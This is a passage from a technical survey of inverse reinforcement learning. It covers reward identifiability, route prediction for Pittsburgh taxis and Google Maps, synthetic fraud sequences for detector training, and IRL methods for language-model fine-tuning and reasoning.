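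A second expert can resolve such cases. For d linearly independent features, Rolland and colleagues extend their matrix with the feature values and show that a rank of 2n + d identifies the weights exactly. If some combination of the features is constant, the highest possible rank is 2n + d − 1, which identifies the reward up to a constant. They applied this to a standard model of a firm's investment, with 400 combinations of capital and productivity. Without features, two environments gave a rank of 552, below the required 799. Adding features for sales, remaining capital and investment raised the rank to the maximum of 803, and the method recovered all three weights.

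Known reference rewards, such as GenPQR's normalisation, can also supply the n equations needed to find the n unknown values. If the observer assumes that staying earns nothing on either side of the river, only the first reward remains possible. That assumption would be wrong for the second driver, who gains 1 from staying in the south.

A known deadline can work too, because the future matters less as it approaches. On the last day before moving away, the second driver would cross from the north 27% of the time. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is identified up to a constant under these conditions:

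- The reward is the same at every step, and the observer knows the reward for the final state.
- The observer knows the policy at each step before the deadline.
- Every state is reachable from the start in exactly T − 1 steps, where T is the number of decisions.
- For each possible sequence of T actions, list the expected discounted time in each state. These lists must span all n dimensions.

All these results also require the right model of the expert, including the entropy weight.

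### How different the environments must be

Even when the rank condition holds, noisy data can make two rewards hard to tell apart. After the closure, the first driver would try to cross on 50% of days in the north and the second on 27%, and about twenty such days would usually be enough to tell them apart. If the police turned back only one driver in ten, the second driver would try to cross on 48% of days. The rank condition would still hold, but telling 48% from 50% would take about 2,500 days.

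Errors in the estimated transitions cause a similar problem, since a tiny error can change a matrix's rank. Rolland and colleagues give a sufficient condition that allows for such errors. If each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the truth, the true environments meet the rank condition whenever the second-smallest singular value of the matrix built from the estimates exceeds ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor.

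In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the difference between two environments as an angle. For given transitions, the shaping terms form a subspace of the space of all rewards. Any two of these subspaces share the constant rewards, so the first principal angle between them is always zero. The second principal angle is the smallest angle between the remaining directions. The larger it is, the better a reward learned from both experts transfers to a new environment. In the river example, this angle is 19 degrees for the full closure and about 1.5 degrees when the police turn back one driver in ten.

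A reward learned from one expert, with no restrictions on its form, fails to transfer exactly to some transition dynamics arbitrarily close to the original ones. Approximate transfer to a very similar environment is still possible when even the largest angle is small. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates and builds on this result. Good scores in a few changed simulators, such as those Trust Region IRL achieves, therefore don't show that a method has identified the reward.

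### Choosing the smallest reward

Belomestny and colleagues introduced a least-squares step in December 2025. Among all the rewards that fit the policy, it chooses the one with the smallest average squared value over the states and actions that the expert visits. This reward is unique, and their error bounds limit how far the estimated reward can be from it.

Those bounds depend on how smoothly the soft Q function varies with the state. If it has b degrees of smoothness and the state has m dimensions, the squared error after N recorded steps shrinks like

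N^(−2b/(2b + m))

up to logarithmic factors. With b = 2 and m = 4, a hundred times more data divides the squared error by 10. With m = 20, it divides it by only about 2. A lower bound has the same exponent, so no method can do fundamentally better on the problem it covers, where the shaping function is already known.

The theory assumes that there are finitely many actions, that the expert always chooses each with a probability above some positive minimum, and that the starting point's influence on the expert's record gradually fades. The observer must know the discount factor and entropy weight. The basic version also requires the exact transition probabilities and the long-run frequency of each state. When these are unknown, the paper provides another algorithm that estimates the required quantities from the record and has a separate error bound.

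The abstract says that the framework "resolves this ambiguity", but the paper later explains that least squares only picks one of the rewards that fit. For both drivers in the river example, the smallest reward that fits is zero everywhere, so more data would bring the estimate closer to zero even if the second driver's reward were the true one.

The chosen reward can also change while the driver's preferences stay the same. After the closure, the second driver ends up in the north, and the smallest fitting reward there makes crossing worse than staying by 1. A difference between two people's least-squares rewards may therefore reflect where they live rather than what they want.

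### Many people in one environment

Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study many people with different rewards in the same environment, the reverse of the two-expert case. Their example is predicting how commuters will re-route when a city closes a train line. Each commuter's log covers only part of the network, which makes it hard to learn that person's reward elsewhere.

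The method, published in October 2026, assumes that people's choices vary along a few shared dimensions. It puts everyone's log-odds for each action in a table and models each person's entries as a weighted combination of k shared basis functions. GenPQR's regressions then convert the basis functions into rewards, and each person's weights combine these into that person's reward. The regressions take a lot of computation, but they run only k times, however many people there are.

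Pooling data across people doesn't remove the shaping ambiguity, because everyone faces the same transitions. Tran and colleagues avoid it by assuming a known normalisation that holds for every person. Their guarantee also requires the low-rank assumption to be exact and the data to cover every direction in which the table could be wrong. At a minimum, the people who visit each state must differ enough to span all the shared dimensions. If only hurried commuters use a station, we can't learn from their logs how thrifty ones would behave there.

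Under these conditions, the bound on the loss of value in the new environment shrinks roughly as √(k/n), where n is now the number of recorded decisions. The bound grows when coverage is weak or when the new environment leads people to states where the reward estimate is poor.

The experiments used three simulated domains with four hidden preferences. With 128 people and 500 decisions each, Tran and colleagues measured the correlation between learned and true rewards in states missing from a person's own log:

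| Domain | Pooled method | Separate GenPQR for each person |
|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Four-room maze | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Recommender system | 0.78 | 0.18 |

The only test of transfer was in the recommender system, where each user's favourite genre was made increasingly rare. For every additional 10% of time that users spent in states missing from their own logs, normalised return fell by 17.6 percentage points with GenPQR and 17.1 with IQ-Learn. It showed no clear decline with the pooled method.

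These are good results for learning from incomplete logs, but they don't test whether the true reward can be identified, because the scores compare rewards after applying the normalisation. The experiments also used a faster approximation that the main theorem doesn't cover, though a direct comparison found little loss of accuracy.

### Which uses need the true reward

Predicting or imitating the expert in the same environment doesn't require the true reward, since every reward in the set gives the same policy. Comparing the values of two policies in that environment doesn't require it either.

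Transfer to new transitions requires more, because the rewards that still fit must all lead to the same behaviour in the new environment. This is the weaker condition that Rolland and colleagues identified. Explanation requires the most, because an observer must rule out one of the two rewards to say whether the driver likes the south side or is indifferent to it, even if the bridge never closes.

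Economists face the same problem when a government changes its policy. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people adapt their decision rules to such changes, so a model that only summarises past decisions can mislead. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. The tax has varied little, so economists have little data on how buyers would respond to a lower rate. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and simulated alternatives. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher petrol tax could make most Danes better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. Economists could use a model of choice probabilities alone to forecast sales under the old tax, but not to work out who would be better off under the new one.

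## How well does it work on real behaviour?

Most of the tests described so far used simulated experts whose true reward the researchers knew. Researchers don't know a real person's true reward, so they can instead check whether a method predicts what people do, whether its imitations are good enough to use, or whether the learned reward looks plausible.

### Pittsburgh's taxi drivers

MaxEnt IRL began as a way to model how people choose routes. Ziebart and colleagues tested it on GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours over 12 weeks. They matched the GPS points to Pittsburgh's road map and split the records into about 13,000 trips, ending a trip whenever a car stopped for long enough. They discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403.

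The reward had 22 features, which counted the miles driven on each type of road, in each speed range and on roads with each number of lanes, plus the turns of each kind. All drivers and destinations shared one set of weights. The model included only a fixed class of reasonably good paths, to save time and limit loops.

Each model received the start and end of a test trip and had to predict the route:

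| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action-based, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Action-based, cheapest path | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| MaxEnt IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% |

MaxEnt IRL's lead over every other model was small but statistically significant at the 1% level. It matched 3.5 percentage points more distance than maximum-margin planning and only one point more than the better version of the action-based model, which has label bias. Predicting the fastest route from road speeds alone already matched 72% of the distance. Compared with that model, MaxEnt IRL reduced the unmatched distance by just under a quarter.

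A probability model also provides information that a single predicted route doesn't, such as how probable each trip is. The average log probability of a trip was −6.85 under MaxEnt IRL and −7.91 under the action-based model, so a typical trip was about 2.9 times as probable under MaxEnt IRL. However, Ziebart and colleagues describe these as training trips in the text and as withheld trips in the caption, so the figures may not measure how well the models predict new trips.

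The model can also guess where a driver is going. After a driver has gone from A to B, Bayes' rule gives

P(destination | route so far) ∝ P(destination) × Z(B to destination) / Z(A to destination)

where Z sums the exponentiated rewards of all routes between two places. Suppose the station and the airport are equally likely destinations, each 10 minutes from A. At B, the station is 7 minutes away and the airport 12. If each minute has a reward of −0.2 and we count only the best route to each place, the ratios are exp(0.6) and exp(−0.4), so the probability of the station is 73%. Ziebart and colleagues tried this on trips ending at one of five places in the city.

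The learned weights were also converted into seconds. Each additional road segment, for example, was equivalent to 1.4 seconds, which penalises paths made of many short roads. This penalty seems plausible, but there was no independent evidence of what the drivers wanted.

### Planning routes for Google Maps

Fifteen years later, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues applied the same idea to a worldwide road network with 200 million states (*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, 2023). They trained on about 110 million routes and validated on 10 million, all recorded within two weeks.

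Google learned a reward instead of a policy because each destination needs a different policy, while the same road-segment rewards work for every destination. Google can compute these rewards in advance, store them and find the best route for each request with a fast graph search.

Training is harder, because the gradient needs the model's own routes for each demonstrated trip. The backward pass of MaxEnt IRL normally starts at the destination and spreads outwards one road at a time, so a long trip takes many rounds. Barnes and colleagues introduced a shortcut called Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP):

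1. Use Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, to find the reward of the best route from every state to the destination.
2. Starting from these values, run H rounds of soft value iteration.
3. Follow the resulting random policy for H steps, then take the best route for the rest of the trip.

This is essentially maximum-margin planning when H = 0, the action-based model when H = 1, and MaxEnt IRL when H is unlimited. Ziebart's sketch shows three equally good paths, two of which share their first stretch. The model predicts that half the drivers take the shared stretch when H = 1 and two-thirds when H = 2, which matches MaxEnt IRL. The label bias at the first junction therefore disappears once the horizon reaches the next fork.

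RHIP with a horizon of 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than MaxEnt IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan similarly, weighing many options nearby and approximating the rest. RHIP's finite horizon also avoids a problem with MaxEnt IRL, whose training became unstable when rewards came close to zero because Z can then become infinite.

They also divided the world into regions, each with its own reward model, and compressed the map by merging any segment that has only one exit with the segment it leads to. This compression, together with splitting up the busiest junctions, made training 2.7 times as fast with almost no effect on accuracy.

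They compared methods in nine metropolitan areas, counting a route as correct only if it matched the driver's exactly. The full reward in this table combines a neural network with a separate weight for every road segment:

| Method | Reward | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | Travel time | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with penalties | Tuned by hand | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| RHIP | Linear | 45.5% | 49.4% |
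| RHIP | Neural network | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Maximum-margin planning | One weight per segment | 48.5% | 52.3% |
| Action-based | Full | 49.9% | 55.5% |
| MaxEnt IRL | Full | 50.1% | 54.9% |
| RHIP | Full | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The choice among the three probabilistic methods made little difference. RHIP beat the next-best method by about 0.2 percentage points for both kinds of vehicle, and Barnes and colleagues used a lenient threshold for statistical significance, p < 0.122. The choice of reward mattered more. For driving, RHIP gained 7.6 points over the hand-tuned penalties. A linear reward accounts for 2.8 of those points, and most of the rest came from adding the weights for individual segments.

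Those weights can reflect map errors as well as drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate never closes. The model learned a large bonus for that segment, which cancelled the error. The bonus improves routes in Nottingham, but it doesn't reflect what drivers like and can't help in another town. Models trained in one region also did worse in others, which may be due to local preferences, local map errors or both.

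For the worldwide driving model, exact matches rose from 42.8% with the hand-tuned penalties to 49.6%, a relative improvement of about 16%. The often-quoted 24% improvement for two-wheelers is also relative and covers only the nine metropolitan areas. Training took 1.4 GPU-years.

Like the taxi study, this tested prediction. The trips came from people using Google Maps for navigation, and many of them may have followed the route it suggested, so a match between the predicted and actual routes could partly be due to the app's recommendations. Barnes and colleagues also warn that imperfect demonstrations will have taught the model some rewards that don't reflect users' preferences.

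### Imitating payment fraud

Accurate route prediction is useful in itself, but fraud investigators want imitations of fraud that give a detector new patterns to learn. PaySeqGen, the system He and colleagues built at the payments company Ant International, treats a fraudster's attempts as a sequence of choices. Each action sets the card, device, amount, waiting time and other details of the next payment. The state is the history of payments and their outcomes, such as a rejection.

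There are too many possible payments to list, so PaySeqGen chooses among 64 candidates at each step. It bases 48 on changes that real fraudsters made in similar situations and builds the other 16 by recombining details more freely. A fixed model adapted from the company's risk-control system simulates whether each payment succeeds. Training alternates between improving the policy and updating a linear reward with the usual gradient.

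The data covered 1.29 million users and 26.28 million payments. He and colleagues added synthetic fraud equal to about 2.5% of the training set and retrained four detectors. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of all fraud that a detector places among the riskiest 2% of cases:

| Detector | PaySeqGen | Behavioural cloning | Repeating real fraud cases |
|---|---|---|---|
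| Ant's production model | +1.62 | −0.36 | +1.09 |
| GraphSAGE, a graph network | +4.56 | +3.38 | +1.10 |
| TabFormer, a transformer | −1.61 | −2.97 | −1.68 |
| XGBoost, based on decision trees | −0.05 | −1.27 | +0.33 |

The cloned policy had the same architecture as PaySeqGen and proposed candidates in the same way. PaySeqGen did better with all four detectors, so learning a reward and training on it seems to help. But two detectors caught less fraud than they had without any synthetic data, and just repeating real cases gave about two-thirds of the gain on the production model.

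In a 30-day live test, training two production detectors with added data raised this share from 40.7% to 43.9% and from 41.8% to 44.6%. The company identified 393 additional fraudulent payments and prevented US$9,738 in losses. He and colleagues compared these detectors only with versions trained without added data, so the live test doesn't show whether repeating real cases in the training data would have worked as well.

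In one real sequence, the reward was high for a stretch in which someone retried the same amount on several cards in quick succession, then switched to a lower amount. A rule based on this pattern matched 3.95% of fraudulent sequences and 0.25% of legitimate ones. The reward is therefore a useful guide to where an analyst should look.

### The same formula in language models

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this as an MDP without a reward. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. Transitions are therefore known and deterministic, which avoids the bias towards gambles in MaxEnt IRL and RE-IRL.

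Developers often fine-tune a model by maximising a reward r(x, y) for answering prompt x with y, minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model π_ref, usually the model before this stage of training. The best policy is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

This is the RE-IRL formula, with the reference model as the baseline and r/β in place of θ · f. Suppose the reference model answers correctly 10% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. The share of correct answers then rises to 45% with β = 0.5 and to more than 99.9% with β = 0.1.

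The two methods share this formula, but RE-IRL infers the reward from demonstrations, while reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually infers it from people's choices between pairs of answers, using the same probability model as T-REX. Sun and van der Schaar count this as a kind of IRL too, and point out that people find it easier to choose between answers than to write ideal ones.

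Rearranging the formula gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this to train the policy on people's choices without a separate reward model. As with RE-IRL, the reward implied by a policy depends on the reference.

### Can IRL improve on supervised fine-tuning?

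Given demonstrations, most developers use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a form of behavioural cloning that trains the model to make the expert's next token as probable as possible. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) presents IRL as the same objective with one extra constraint, that the policy must be optimal for some reward. This constraint has no effect if any reward is allowed. IRL can therefore improve on SFT only by restricting the reward, by training on the model's own answers, or by using the learned reward for something else.

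Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, limited the reward. Barnes was also a co-author. They rewrote IQ-Learn so that it minimises the average, over the expert's tokens, of

λ(log π(a | s) + V(s) − γV(s′))² − log π(a | s)

The second term is the SFT loss. The expression in brackets is the reward implied by the soft Bellman equations, up to scale, so the first term penalises large rewards. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary SFT.

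"Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested models from Google's T5 and PaLM 2 families on summarisation, translation and school mathematics. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, IQ-Learn produced small gains in performance and, on T5, larger gains in the variety of answers. The model didn't have to generate text during IQ-Learn training, but each update on the largest T5 model took about 31% longer than with supervised fine-tuning. GAIL was difficult to keep stable, especially on PaLM 2.

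The researchers had no true reward to compare with, so they tested whether answers with higher learned rewards also scored better on standard metrics. They used a version of IQ-Learn that also trained on some of the model's own answers. The learned reward's rank correlation was 0.64 with word overlap for summaries and 0.43 with a translation score, but only 0.17 with correctness on mathematics problems. For ordinary SFT, the correlations were all close to zero. The learned reward apparently captured the quality of a summary better than the correctness of an answer.

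Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, instead ran SFT first and then extracted a reward from the result:

r(s, a) = log π_SFT(a | s) − log π_half(a | s)

Here π_half is a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning on this reward improved all four models tested, which had 4 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o, used as the judge, rated the new answers better than the SFT model's in 55% to 67% of comparisons, depending on the model and the set of prompts.

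The halfway copy was essential, because without it the win rate was between 40% and 51%, so the extra training usually made the model worse. Log probabilities are never positive, so a reward of log π_SFT alone favours short answers. An answer of ten tokens, each with a probability of one half, scores −6.9, while an answer of twenty such tokens scores −13.9. Subtracting the halfway model's log probabilities largely removes this bias.

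This reward comes entirely from demonstrations that SFT already used, so the improvement can't come from new information about what the expert wants. If a KL penalty keeps the policy near the SFT model, the optimal policy is proportional to π_SFT × (π_SFT/π_half)^(1/β). This policy moves further in the direction fine-tuning was already taking the model. That may help, but a judge's preference for the result is only weak evidence that this is the expert's reward.

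### Learning to reason from answers

Larger gains have come from methods that let the model practise. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, start with questions and expert answers that include no reasoning. To maximise the likelihood of an answer, a model that reasons first would have to add up its probability over every possible chain of reasoning. Their method, RARO, avoids this with an adversarial game similar to GAIL:

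1. The model reasons about a question and writes an answer.
2. A critic, which is the same model with a different prompt, compares this answer with the expert's without knowing which is which. It names the expert's answer or declares a tie.
3. The critic earns a reward for being right, and the policy earns one when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's. Both earn a partial reward for a tie.

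The tie matters because a critic facing two equally good answers would otherwise have to guess, and its guesses would add noise to the training. Cai and colleagues compared RARO with SFT, with other methods that don't check answers automatically, and with reinforcement learning that does:

| Task and model size | SFT | Best other method without checking | RARO | With automatic checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
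| Number puzzles, 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | 35.7% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| Mathematics, 3 billion | 39.0% | 43.1% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the expert's, 7 billion | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | Not possible |

RARO clearly beat SFT, but SFT was a weak baseline on the mathematics. SFT lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 44.2% to 42.3%, probably because training on bare answers leads a model to skip the reasoning. Also, a critic that sees two answers to a mathematics problem can detect when they agree, which is close to checking against an answer key. The poems are a better test of learning without an answer key, although another language model, GPT-5, judged them.

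The critic is still useful after training. When it picked the best of 16 answers in a knockout tournament, the smallest model's mathematics score rose from 41.3% to 53.6%. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) also trains a model to reason without examples of reasoning. The model's only reward is the probability a judge assigns to its answer being the reference.

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) use demonstrations that include the reasoning. Their method, R-AIRL, trains a critic to score each token and then trains the policy on those scores. They found that a critic trained only to separate the expert's text from the policy's learns to recognise style. They therefore also label the policy's text as good when its final answer agrees with the expert's, and label expert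 text with deliberately inserted errors as bad.

R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset if we take the best of its three versions for each combination. The version that scores only the end of the answer also beat SFT in seven. Its clear wins were on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where one model reached 85.8% against 70.1% for SFT. Its other four wins were within the margin of error. On GSM8K, agreeing with the expert's final answer is nearly the same as being correct, so these wins don't show that imitation alone would have been enough.

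Scoring every token was much less reliable, and the same model's score on GSM8K fell to 38.4%. Using the learned reward to choose among 16 answers raised the score to 55.7%, the largest such gain in the study, but this was still well below SFT.

Fanconi and colleagues also tested the reward by changing one number or operation in a correct solution and looking for the sharpest fall in the token-by-token reward. For the best model, this fall was within one token of the error 66% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. This is better evidence for a plausible reward than a higher test score, because the researchers knew where the error was. However, they had trained the critic on text with deliberately inserted errors, so natural mistakes may be harder to find.
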